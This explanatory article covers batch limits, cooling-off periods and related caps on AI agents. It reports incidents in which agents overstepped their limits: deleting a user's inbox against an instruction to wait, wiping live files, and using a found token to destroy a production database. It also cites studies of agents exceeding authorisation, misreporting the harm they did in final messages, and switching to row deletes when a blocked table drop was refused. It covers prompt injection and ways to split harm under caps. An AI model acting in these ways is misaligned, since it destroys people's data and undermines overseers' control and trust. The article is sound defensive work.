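# Batch limits and cooling-off periods for AI agents

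## What are batch limits and cooling-off periods?

Batch limits and cooling-off periods are controls on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in other systems, such as deleting files, sending messages or making payments. A batch limit caps the number or total value of changes that one approval can authorise. A cooling-off period is a delay between when an action is requested and when its effect becomes permanent, during which someone can cancel it. Both limit the damage from an error that nobody has noticed yet.

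An incident from February 2026 shows this kind of error. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent connected to her email, to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her post, which Willison (2026) reproduces. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was too large for the model's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The software made room by compressing the older part of the session, which engineers call compaction. The compressed version left out the instruction to wait, and the agent started deleting.

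Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it not to do that at 6:01, and was writing in capitals by 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. Yue could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and killed the processes there, as Tom's Hardware reported in *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. It is unclear how much mail she lost. Her post gives no count, and other accounts differ. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, quotes a researcher who said that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database entry, *Incident 1542* (2026), records only an attempt.

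One command in the screenshot searched for at most twenty messages at a time, and a comment in another set the agent to keep looping until everything old was gone. The twenty-message limit did not protect Yue, because the agent could start each new batch without new approval.

### Approvals, blast radius and detection time

An approval is a decision by a person or an automated reviewer that lets an agent carry out a stated action or set of actions. The survey *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that systems differ a good deal in how much one approval covers. With ChatGPT Actions, the user approves each use of a tool. IsolateGPT, a research system, bundles related actions into one decision, and with the coding agent Devin, the user approves a whole plan. Choosing "always allow" in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces many later decisions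 with a single one at the start, so one bad decision can authorise any number of changes.

The blast radius is the most damage that one error or compromise can do before someone stops it. It depends on how fast the agent acts and on the detection time, which is the time from the start of the error until someone who can stop it knows about it. Yue knew within minutes, but she couldn't stop it until she reached the Mac mini.

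Agents can act much faster than people can react. In September 2026 a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 live project files in 103 seconds, a case TechRadar covered in *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. At that rate, about 470 files a second, a person who took ten seconds to react would lose over 4,000 more files. The developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone, according to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), and the first ten of eleven tasks went well. In the last, the test area contained 614 folders that were pointers to the live files, and the agent followed them while cleaning up. The account rests on the developer's Reddit post, which is no longer online.

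Yue's agent and this one made their own mistakes. An agent can also go wrong through prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads so that it follows the attacker instead of its user. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Any message in Yue's inbox could have carried such an instruction. A cap on changes applies in either case, but an attacker who knows the cap can deliberately use the allowed changes on the most valuable targets.

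### The controls in one example

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for three years. Three thousand accounts qualify, but the agent also counts accounts with a blank login date as unused. Those 9,000 accounts belong to active customers who order by phone, so the agent's list has 12,000 accounts. With no controls, it deletes ten accounts a second and finishes in twenty minutes. The first complaint reaches someone who can stop the agent only after two hours, when all 12,000 accounts are already gone.

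| Control | Definition | Setting | Accounts erased for good after two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch limit | A cap on the number, or the total value, of changes that one approval can authorise | 200 accounts per approval | 200 for each approval the reviewer gives |
| Rate limit | A cap on how many actions the agent may take in a given time, whoever approved them | 100 accounts an hour | 200 |
| Running total cap | A cap on the sum of an agent's actions over a period, which counts many small actions together | 500 accounts a week | 500 |
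| Cooling-off period | A set time between the request for an action and its permanent effect, during which someone can cancel it | 7 days | None |
| Soft delete | A deletion that takes the data out of use at once but erases it only after a set time | 30 days | None |

The batch limit works by prompting a reviewer to take a second look. People who face many similar prompts tend to approve them by habit, and if the reviewer approves sixty batches in a row this way, the agent gets through the whole list. The rate limit needs no reviewer, but it depends on how quickly someone notices the problem. At 100 accounts an hour, an error that goes unnoticed for two days will affect 4,800 accounts. The cap on the running total would still hold the number to 500 after those two days, and would allow more only when a new week begins.

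One reason to keep batches small is that errors take a while to show. According to a blog post from the IET, a British engineering institution, the first few actions of a bulk update tend to look fine, and the problem becomes visible around the thousandth. Its author recommends limiting the size of a change to contain its impact, and its speed to give people time to notice a problem.

A soft delete is one form of cooling-off period, but in this example it is more likely to expose the mistake than a wait before the deletion. Suppose the company puts every deletion on hold for seven days, where a hold means that an action is waiting out its cooling-off period or waiting for an approval. The 9,000 active customers can still use their accounts, so nobody complains, and the week may pass without anyone learning of the mistake unless someone reads the list. Under a soft delete, those customers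 lose access within twenty minutes. This harms them, but their complaints expose the error and the company can restore every account. In both versions, the erasure is the commit point, the moment after which the system that took an action can no longer revoke it. Cloud companies already offer this kind of protection. In *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), Railway announced a 48-hour soft delete for storage volumes that customers remove through its programming interface, as its dashboard already offered.

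The caps also slow the job when the agent is right. Deleting the 3,000 accounts that really are old would take fifteen approvals under the batch limit, thirty hours under the rate limit, and six weeks under the running total cap.

### Permissions and classifiers

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. The Australian Signals Directorate and other agencies advise giving an agent only the access its task requires. That is sound advice, but permissions are usually coarse. Software that lets an agent delete one customer account normally lets it delete all of them. Read-only access would have protected Yue's mail while the agent was making suggestions, but she wanted it to act once she agreed, which required permission to delete.

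Claude Code's auto mode runs each command past a classifier, an automated reviewer that tries to recognise bad actions. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, gives an example from inside the company. In a long session, Anthropic's model Claude tried to kill processes en masse across roughly two thousand pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs its programs. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down AI training in progress on hundreds of processors. The classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

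In that case the classifier did better than a batch limit would have. A limit of twenty pods would still have let the agent delete twenty. But classifiers also miss some dangerous actions. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic swapped a clearly dangerous command into each session. The classifier blocked 937 of these commands, far more than the testers caught, and let 116 through. On synthetic attacks that the safety company Apollo Research helped to build, the classifier's miss rate was 7% after improvements. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

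A cap applies whether or not a command is bad, so it also limits the dangerous commands that the classifier misses. If a classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands, as in the experiment, the average loss from a dangerous command aimed at 2,000 pods is 220 pods. With a batch limit of twenty and a reviewer who refuses the second batch, the average falls to about two. The two controls therefore work better together than either does alone, at least where an action has many targets.

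These controls work only if the count is kept outside the agent. Yue's instruction to wait was in effect an approval rule, but it existed only in the conversation, and compaction removed it. Compaction could also have removed an instruction to delete no more than fifty messages. The mail service, or a program between it and the agent, has to count the deletions and refuse the fifty-first.

None of these controls can ensure that an approved action is correct. Even a batch limit of one does not help when a single action does all the damage. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software start-up, in one call. A cooling-off period can help in such a case if someone checks before the period ends. It does much less once an agent has sent an email or exposed a password.

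### How often agents exceed their authority

All of these controls have drawbacks, so it matters how often agents do things their users did not authorise. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. The researchers, at Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions. For each case, they recorded what the user had asked for, what would count as finishing the task, and which actions lay outside the request. They rebuilt the cases as tasks in a simulated environment and varied the setting, the stakes and the source of pressure on the agent, bringing the total to 286 tasks. Four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, attempted every task in three harnesses (the software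 that connects a model to its tools), for a total of 6,864 runs.

The environment did not block the unauthorized action, but the agent could always finish the task without it. A simulated user answered any questions the agent asked. A run counted as out of authorization if the agent took at least one of the listed actions, even if no harm followed.

Agents did so in 19.2% of runs. Rates for each combination of model, reasoning effort and harness ranged from 10.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6% for GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high).

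Some of these oversteps are trivial, such as reacting to the user's own proposed code change. Tasks in which the overstep did no direct harm make up 36.6% of the total. That leaves about 12% of all runs with a damaging kind of overstep, such as exposing private data, losing money or destroying records.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authorisation in one of them. This seems too strong, because every task is based on a real overstep and puts some pressure on the agent. The rate therefore describes situations that encourage overstepping and probably overstates what happens in ordinary work. Other features of the design lower the estimate. The judging model looked only for the listed actions, and each run had a five-minute deadline, which excludes long unattended jobs, where an error has the most time to spread. The study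 also records whether an agent overstepped but not how many changes it made, which is what a batch limit restricts.

In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures and 17.6% under prompt injection, so defences aimed only at attackers would leave much of the problem in place. One of the ordinary pressures was more input than the context window could hold, which is what happened to Yue. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, against 21.6% for those that did not, although this is an association and asking may not be the cause.

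*SNARE* (2026) reports that coding agents took unauthorised extra actions in 19.51% of harmless coding tasks. The closeness to 19.2% is probably a coincidence, since both benchmarks use scenarios designed to draw the behaviour out. There is less evidence from real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The share among all sessions must be far lower if flagged sessions are rare.

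Clear instructions reduce overstepping. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code on matched pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the prompt spelled out what the user had authorised. The agent overstepped 17.1% of the time without that statement and never with it.

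## What would each limit have changed in two real deletions?

Two real deletions have timelines detailed enough to work out how much damage each limit would have prevented. In April 2022, staff at Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, deleted 883 customer sites by mistake. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes reservation software for car rental businesses.

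At both Atlassian and PocketOS, a valid command ran as designed on the wrong target. People ran the Atlassian deletion without an agent, but agents often make the same kind of error. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 72 incidents in which an AI agent caused real-world harm, 62 of them without an attacker. The most common harm was data loss (32 incidents), and the most common cause was an action on the wrong target (23). The catalogue covers only publicly reported incidents, so it probably favours dramatic ones.

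### Atlassian, 5 April 2022

Atlassian had bought an add-on called Insight, built its functions into one of its own products, and wanted to remove the old standalone version from customers' sites. One team requested the removal and another ran it with an existing script. The first team should have supplied the identifiers of the installed apps but instead supplied those of the whole sites. The programming interface accepted both kinds and deleted whichever app or site an identifier belonged to, without warning which it was about to delete. Atlassian (2022) explained this in a post-incident review, which also gives the times below, all in UTC.

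The script had passed peer review, but the reviewers checked only which function it called and how, not what the identifiers referred to. It had also passed in staging, a separate test environment, where those identifiers did not exist. It then ran on 30 real sites and removed the app from each with no side effects.

That trial batch tested the script but not the list used in the main run, which contained the fault. The team had collected the trial's 30 identifiers before the mix-up, and they were correct. A trial with 30 entries from the later list would have deleted 30 sites and exposed the error, provided someone looked at the sites afterwards.

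The main run deleted 883 sites one after another between 07:38 and 08:01, about 38 a minute. The first customer ticket came at 07:46, when roughly 300 sites were already gone. Atlassian's internal monitoring detected nothing, because the deletions went through a standard workflow and presumably looked intentional. Atlassian declared a major incident at 08:17. By the time it confirmed, at 08:53, that the ticket and the script were connected, the script had been finished for 52 minutes.

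Some customers waited 14 days to get their sites back. Atlassian had backups, and it reports that no customer lost more than five minutes of data. But it had only restored small numbers of sites at a time before. Its first method involved about 70 steps and would have taken three weeks to restore everyone's sites. A second method, which reused the old site identifiers, restored 771 of the 883 sites between 14 and 17 April.

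### Fifty sites at a time

Suppose the script had worked in batches of n sites, with a wait of h between the start of one batch and the start of the next. Let T be the detection time. Batches start at time 0, h, 2h and so on, so the number that have started by time T is T/h rounded down, plus one for the batch at time zero. Each batch deletes at most n sites, which gives

damage ≤ n × (⌊T/h⌋ + 1)

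where the half-brackets mean rounding down. At Atlassian, T was 75 minutes, from 07:38 to 08:53. With batches of 50 and a wait of one hour, two batches start in that time and 100 sites are lost. With a wait of two hours, only the first batch has started and the loss is 50.

Deleting from 883 sites would have taken 18 batches with 17 waits between them. With two-hour waits, the last batch would have started 34 hours after the first, whereas the real run took 23 minutes. The delay would hardly have mattered, since Atlassian had finished integrating Insight in 2021 and had left the old version in place for months.

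| Sites per batch | Wait between batch starts | Most sites deleted by 08:53 | Time until the last batch starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 minutes | 800 | 1 hour 25 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour | 100 | 17 hours |
| 50 | 2 hours | 50 | 34 hours |
| 100 | 2 hours | 100 | 16 hours |
| 10 | 2 hours | 10 | 176 hours |

Small batches do little to limit the loss unless the wait between them is long enough. With five minutes between batches, the script could still have deleted 800 sites before anyone understood what was happening. Once the wait is longer than T, only a smaller batch reduces the loss further.

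A new approval for each batch would not have helped much by itself either. A reviewer would have approved the second batch if they had checked it the way colleagues had checked the script. The wait helps because it allows time for evidence from the first batch to arrive.

The calculation assumes that T would still have been 75 minutes, which is doubtful, because fewer deleted sites mean fewer people who might complain. Many of the 883 sites were inactive, free or small, and some belonged to Atlassian. Most affected customers could not file a support ticket normally, because the form required a valid site address and the script had deleted theirs.

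The times allow a rough correction. By 07:46 about 300 sites had been down for an average of four minutes each, so the first ticket came after some 1,200 site-minutes of outage. Fifty sites would take about 25 minutes to reach that total. If the rest of the investigation had taken the same time, T would have been about 92 minutes, and the two-hour wait would still have limited the loss to 50 sites. But this estimate rests on a single ticket. If the first batch had contained only dormant sites, there might have been no complaint for days, while another 50 sites were deleted every two hours.

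T could also have been shorter. If the incident team had paused all maintenance scripts when it declared the incident at 08:17, T would have been 39 minutes, and a one-hour wait would have held the loss to 50 sites. If someone had instead opened a few of the first 50 sites and found them missing within ten minutes, a fifteen-minute wait would have been enough, and the whole job would have taken a little over four hours.

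The other caps would have helped too. Under a rate limit of 50 sites an hour, spread evenly, the script would have deleted about 63 sites by 08:53. A running total cap of 100 sites a day would have stopped the script within three minutes, before anyone had noticed a problem, but the full job would have taken nine days.

A smaller loss would also have been easier to repair. Atlassian restored 112 sites with its first, slower method, so it could probably have restored 50 without developing a second one.

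### PocketOS, 24 April 2026

PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds to a single command. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the coding tool Cursor was doing a routine task in staging with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 when it hit a credential mismatch. The agent tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. It found the token it needed, a kind of password that lets a program use Railway's interface, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of production volumes.

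When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. Such explanations are weak evidence. In tests by Wang and colleagues, one model's final message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. But *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026), an article based partly on an interview with Crane, reports that the volume had the same name in staging and production, which fits the agent's explanation.

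Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. But Abdelwahab, giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, wrote that tokens limited to one workspace or one project existed, though the process for creating a token did not make it obvious which to choose. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented the deletion.

The backups seemed to be gone as well. According to Railway documentation that Crane cited, wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest copy he could restore was three months old. The day after the deletion, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On 27 April he announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, *Victim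 of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*, 2026).

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) reports that the data was recovered from backups that Railway held itself. It also describes a similar case from February 2026, in which a coding agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club and its automated snapshots. That data was recovered a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's cloud support staff held internally. In both cases, a copy survived because the agent could not reach it.

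Customers can't count on such a rescue. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same call and lost production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*).

Even the strictest batch limit would have allowed this deletion, because it was a single call. A cap on the amount of data destroyed would have blocked it, but would also have blocked every legitimate deletion of a large database.

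A delay, by contrast, would have made the deletion reversible. Railway already had one for volumes that customers deleted in the dashboard. It scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed the administrators so that someone could cancel it. Abdelwahab's *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway* describes this system and includes code that shows a weakness. The function deleted the volume immediately unless the request asked for a delay and identified both a user and a set of changes. The agent used the programming interface, where deletions had no delay.

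Crane would have had more than 47 of the 48 hours left to cancel. He was watching the agent work, texts began arriving as systems went down, and he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

A much shorter delay might have failed. Kaya and colleagues had small language models carry out tasks on nine kinds of database, then tried to undo any damage with each database's default tools. On one of them, ClickHouse, this reduced the trials with lost data from 68 to 17. But the researchers ran the undo within seconds of the mistake, and ClickHouse by default lets users restore a dropped table for only eight minutes. That might have been too short for Crane. At Atlassian, the window for the first deleted site would have closed just as the first ticket came in.

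### How the two companies repaired their systems

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites. It later cut the number of internal services that could delete sites, according to a progress update, and designed a delayed deletion. Atlassian said in a further update that it would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it. Users lose access at once, and a status indicator warns the site's administrators, who can ask for the site back during those 14 days. Atlassian's help page *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site* now includes this window, with an exception for customers who choose immediate deletion. Atlassian also changed its emergency contact form so that customers can reach support without logging in, which should help it detect sooner that a site has disappeared.

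On 1 May 2026, Railway announced that it had extended its 48-hour delay to the programming interface. It also delays deleting the volume's backups, which matters as much, because delaying only the volume's deletion would have left PocketOS without its backups.

Both waits are more than 250 times as long as it took to discover the incident that prompted them, but 48 hours can still be too short. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday afternoon, so a 48-hour window would have closed on Sunday afternoon. That would have been enough for PocketOS, whose customers work on Saturdays, but a company that closes for the weekend might not discover a deletion until Monday. A 14-day window would cover the weekend and a short holiday.

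How clearly users are told about a pending deletion may matter more than how long the cooling-off period lasts. Atlassian's administrators see the suspension in their site-management console, and users can't miss it. Railway relies largely on an email. According to prabhuthedev03 (2026), in *Restore deleted PostgreSQL volume within 48-hour window*, a customer in July 2026 realised within about 15 minutes that they had deleted the wrong database volume, but had not received the email with the restoration link. Another customer kept trying to delete the same volume because each call returned a message that it was deleted, yet it stayed in the list. According to meirelon, in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the message did not mention the 48-hour window, and a volume with no service attached did not appear in the dashboard. An agent could easily misread the same message.

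The hold can also cause problems. *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments* describes a user who could not redeploy a service because the old volume still counted towards a storage limit during the 48-hour hold.

Railway's delay may not cover every kind of deletion. Abdelwahab wrote that all deletes now wait 48 hours. But according to Subham, in *Accidentally deleted production project + Postgres*, a customer who asked Railway to restore a whole project was told that deletions through the command line or programming interface were immediate and permanent. That exchange may predate the repair. If it doesn't, an agent could still avoid the delay by deleting the project instead of the volume.

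### Many small changes and one large one

A soft delete would also have helped Atlassian. All 883 sites would still have gone offline within 23 minutes, but Atlassian could have lifted the suspensions instead of rebuilding the sites from backups, and the outage might have lasted hours instead of up to 14 days. A batch limit of 50 with a two-hour wait would have kept more than 800 sites online, but Atlassian would have had to rebuild the other 50. With both controls, about 50 sites would have been offline for a few hours.

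The two kinds of wait also add up differently. Waits between batches come one after another, so halving the batch size roughly doubles the length of the job. Cooling-off periods can run at the same time. If Atlassian had suspended all 883 sites on the same morning, their cooling-off periods would all have ended together two weeks later. A single large action, such as deleting a volume, can't be divided into batches, and a cooling-off period adds only one wait. A batch limit therefore suits a job made up of many small changes, while a cooling-off period suits one large change that isn't urgent.

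However, an agent can turn one kind of job into the other. In one task, Kaya and colleagues told models to free up disk space, with permissions that blocked commands for dropping or emptying a table. In 6 of 36 paired trials on the database PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL, the model was blocked and then deleted rows from the same table with an ordinary delete command. These were small models, and the permissions blocked the large action outright instead of delaying it. But an agent whose volume deletion is delayed could also switch to deleting rows, so a delay on deleting a whole database also needs a cap on deleted rows.

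## How does a batch limit work?

A cap on deleted rows needs a program that counts the rows before they go and can refuse to delete them. This program sits between the agent and the system that the agent wants to change. In the earlier example, a company lets its agent delete 200 unused customer accounts per approval. A complete batch limit would work like this:

1. The agent submits a list of account identifiers and the action it wants to take on them. It can't delete anything itself.
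2. The program looks up each identifier, counts the accounts and refuses the list if there are more than 200.
3. A reviewer reads the list and approves it. The program stores the approval with a digest of the list, a short code computed from its contents. Changing any entry changes the digest.
4. The program deletes the accounts, checking each one against the approved list and crossing it off. It refuses any account that is not on the list.
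5. The approval lapses once the program has crossed off every account or a deadline has passed. The next 200 accounts need a new list and a new approval.

The lookup in step 2 matters because a count doesn't show what the identifiers refer to. Atlassian's list of 883 identifiers would have been the same length if they had referred to apps instead of whole customer sites. If the list had shown the words "customer site" and the site's name beside each identifier, the reviewers would have had a chance to notice the mistake.

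*Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed protocol for authorising transactions, applies most of these steps to payments. In its example, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per payment and $25,000 a month. When the agent wants to pay $3,800, the system confirms the digest of that exact payment, reserves the amount from the monthly allowance and issues an authorisation that works only once. If a payment file needs two approvers, the system issues nothing until both have approved the same digest, so the payment can't go through if they approved different versions. *Provable Authority* (2026) continues the example with a $50,000 payment to a new supplier, which a manager can approve without changing the agent's own limits.

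An approval has to expire after use because an attacker could otherwise submit it again. In tests, *APEX* (2026), a payment system for agents, refused all 20 attempts to reuse an approval.

The reservation also prevents simultaneous requests from together exceeding the limit. Suppose $100 of an allowance remains and two requests for $80 arrive at the same moment. If the program checks both before it records either, it approves $160. It therefore has to set the money aside before it pays, and it should release it after a failure only if the payment certainly did not happen. *AESP* (2026), another payment protocol, releases a reservation only when signing does not complete. Once a signed payment has left the system, the agent could still send it, so the protocol counts the money as spent.

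### Why the count sits outside the model

*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, treats the language model as an untrusted generator of code and argues that operators must assume it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. If the model keeps the count for the batch limit, one such instruction can reset the count. The model can also lose count without an attack, as Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait.

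GitHub hosts software projects, and its agentic workflows use AI agents to help maintain them. The agent neither counts its own changes nor holds the credentials to make them. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft, gives the agent read-only access and has it write each proposed change as a line in a file. After the agent has finished, a separate job with write access reads the file, counts the changes of each type, removes unsafe content and then makes the changes. A manipulated agent can write anything in the file, but it has no credentials to make the changes itself.

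An attacker might also change the limit itself. The specification gives the example of changing a maximum of 1 to −1, which means unlimited. To detect this, the system computes a digest of the settings when it prepares the workflow and checks the digest before running it. The check does not help against someone who controls the project's source files, because they can change the limit before the system computes the digest.

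The count has to cover every path to the data. If an agent can delete accounts through an admin tool, a script and a direct database connection, a cap of 200 on each path allows 600 deletions, and one path without a cap allows any number. PocketOS's agent used a token it found in an unrelated file, so a limit built into its usual tools would not have applied. The count is safest in the target system. If a company can't change that system, it can have a separate program keep the count and hold the only credential that permits deletions.

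A batch limit can also fail if a new credential resets the allowance. *ActWithin* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of limits on batches of payments, requires every valid authorisation for a batch to draw on the same ledger, so that signing an authorisation again does not refill the allowance.

Developers sometimes leave a code path without a limit even when their tools offer one. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, scanned 6,549 agent projects for loops that could keep calling models or tools without an effective bound. Common agent frameworks let developers cap the number of turns, but some developers omit the cap or put it outside the loop that repeats. The scanner reported 74 such loops, and manual review confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. In one project, the program keeps calling the model as long as the model's output contains another web search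 request, and nothing else can end the loop. The 47 projects are under 1% of the sample, but the scanner finds only faults visible in the source code, so the true share is probably higher.

### What to count

Suppose a file store holds 50,000 files and an agent may make ten deletion calls per approval. The agent could make any of these requests:

| Request | Calls | Files deleted | Share of the store |
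|---|---|---|---|
| Delete ten old logs, naming each one | 10 | 10 | 0.02% |
| Delete every log from 2022 with a wildcard | 1 | 400 | 0.8% |
| Delete everything that matches a bare asterisk | 1 | 50,000 | 100% |
| Delete the only copy of the payroll file | 1 | 1 | 0.002% |

All four requests stay within the limit of ten calls. The bare asterisk is an easy mistake to make, because a program that builds its pattern from a folder name followed by an asterisk will produce one whenever the folder name is blank. A cap of 100 files would stop both wildcard requests, while a cap of 1% of the store would stop only the one that deletes everything. No cap on the number of files would protect the payroll file, which needs its own rule.

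To count files, the program has to expand the wildcard into a list before anyone approves the deletion, and then delete the files on that list one by one. If it expands the wildcard only to get the count and then runs the original command, it will also delete any matching files created since the count. Deleting a single item can also remove many others, as when the item is a folder, or a customer whose orders the database then removes automatically. When Claude Code deleted the developer's 48,218 live files, a count of folders would have been only 614.

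GitHub limits both the number of calls and the contents of some calls. GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the current documentation, limits a run to five calls that add labels, however many labels they add. For comments, the specification also limits each call to ten mentions of other users and 50 links. Without the limit on mentions, an agent restricted to one comment could still notify hundreds of people.

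For payments, the obvious unit is money, since one call can pay $9 or $9 million, but a cap on value can let through many small errors. Zheng and colleagues give an example with four payouts of 12, 4, 4 and 4 units. The payer approves one alternative recipient for each payout, allows at most one switch, and then switches the recipient of the 12-unit payout. An attacker controls the agent, and the payments fall due before the system can check which version is current.

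A cap on the value sent to alternative recipients has to be at least 12 units here, or the legitimate switch would fail. But the three small payouts also add up to 12, so the attacker can send the large payout to its old recipient and redirect all three small ones. All 24 units then go to the wrong people. If the program instead allows one switch of any size, the attacker can still send the large payout to its old recipient but can redirect only one small payout, and the loss is 12 + 4 = 16 units.

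The gain is usually smaller than in this example, and it disappears when all the payments are equal. In batches of 16 to 64 payments with simulated amounts, counting switches reduced the worst-case loss by 16–17% when a quarter of the payments could be switched. The reduction was under 3% when only one switch was allowed in a batch of 32 or 64. Counting works here only because the payer has fixed every amount and recipient in advance. An agent that can choose its own amounts also needs a cap on value. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) combines separate limits on a trading agent's order value, number of orders, total exposure and daily losses.

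A limit works better as a share of the whole when a system can safely lose some of its parts but not too many. On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer trying to remove a few servers from part of S3, the company's cloud storage service, entered one input incorrectly and removed more than intended, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*. The lost servers supported two other subsystems, one of which tracks the location of every object stored in the region, and both needed a full restart. The engineer ran the command at 9:37 am, and S3 did not work normally in the region again until 1:54 pm.

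Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and refuses any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. The minimum works even if nobody notices the mistake, and it is harder to get around with repeated commands than a percentage limit. If each command can remove 10% of the remaining servers, ten commands can leave only 35% of the original number. If the tool must also keep at least 80% of the original number, it refuses the third command.

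### Stopping before the first change or at the cap

Microsoft Entra Connect copies user accounts from a company's own directory to Microsoft's cloud. If an administrator accidentally narrows the part of the directory that it copies, the tool treats the accounts left out as deleted and would delete them in the cloud too. By default, the tool stops any export with more than 500 deletions before it deletes any accounts. It emails a warning, and administrators can then list every pending deletion. A company with 400 accounts could still lose them all without reaching the default limit. Microsoft advises each organisation to choose a number that fits its size.

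GitHub's specification has the same all-or-nothing rule. If a workflow may create three issues (entries in a project's list of bugs and tasks) and the agent asks for four, the system creates none. GitHub's stated reason is that a partly completed job may leave the project in an inconsistent state.

Suppose an agent with a cap of 200 is changing the dates in 300 records from day-first to month-first. If the program stops at the cap, 200 records are in the new format and 100 in the old, and nobody can tell whether 03/04 means 3 April or 4 March. If it refuses the whole list at the start, every record is still in the old format. Stopping at the cap does less harm when the changes are independent. For example, an agent that has archived 200 of 300 old emails can archive the rest later.

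A program can refuse a job in advance only if it receives the whole list of changes first. When an agent sends its changes one at a time, the program can't determine how many will follow, so it has to stop at the cap. If a half-finished job would be harmful, the agent therefore has to submit the list first. Refusing the whole job has a drawback too, since a single change over the cap blocks all the good ones.

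A job that is within the limit can still fail halfway for other reasons, such as a lost connection. According to GitHub's documentation, the system does not undo operations that already succeeded. An agent can mark one operation as dependent on another, so it runs only if the earlier one succeeds. This is useful because GitHub counts each type of operation separately. If an agent asks for six label calls and a comment announcing the new labels, the system rejects all the labels but still posts the comment, unless the agent has made the comment depend on the labels.

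GitHub sets most default caps low. In one run, an agent can create one issue, open one pull request (a proposed change to the code) and merge one. It can close ten pull requests, which is easier to reverse than merging them. Security alerts about the code have no default cap. GitHub's documentation is inconsistent about how many other workflows an agent can start per run by default. *Safe Outputs* gives three, while *Rate Limiting Controls* gives one.

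### Splitting the harm into small pieces

The main objection to batch limits is that an agent can stay under the cap and still do a great deal of harm. GitHub's caps reset with each run, so a workflow limited to closing ten pull requests per run can close 1,000 in a hundred runs. An attacker can split a large theft into small payments or spread it over several agents. A faulty agent may cause similar harm unintentionally by repeating its mistake.

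Agents that start other agents make this worse. GitHub gives the example of a workflow that assigns work to three agents, each of which assigns work to three more. If this continues, the fourth round alone starts 81 agents, each with its own allowance. GitHub therefore lets a workflow assign only one agent by default. It also enforces a ten-second wait between assignments and a five-second wait between workflow starts, and users can't switch off either one. These waits spread out the load but are too short for a person to notice a problem and step in.

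The answer to splitting is a running total cap. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, propose two limits for agents that deal with customers, for example by granting refunds. Let v(a) be the size of an action a, usually in money. The agent may act alone only if

v(a) ≤ κ

where κ is the ceiling for one action. Larger actions go to a human approver. The agent must also satisfy

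sum of v(a) over the last Δ days ≤ K

where K is the aggregate ceiling and Δ is the length of the period. If the agent breaches K, it may take no further action on its own until a review. Aldridge and Krawciw want a lower κ for an agent that acts without a person in the loop than for one that only drafts actions for someone to confirm.

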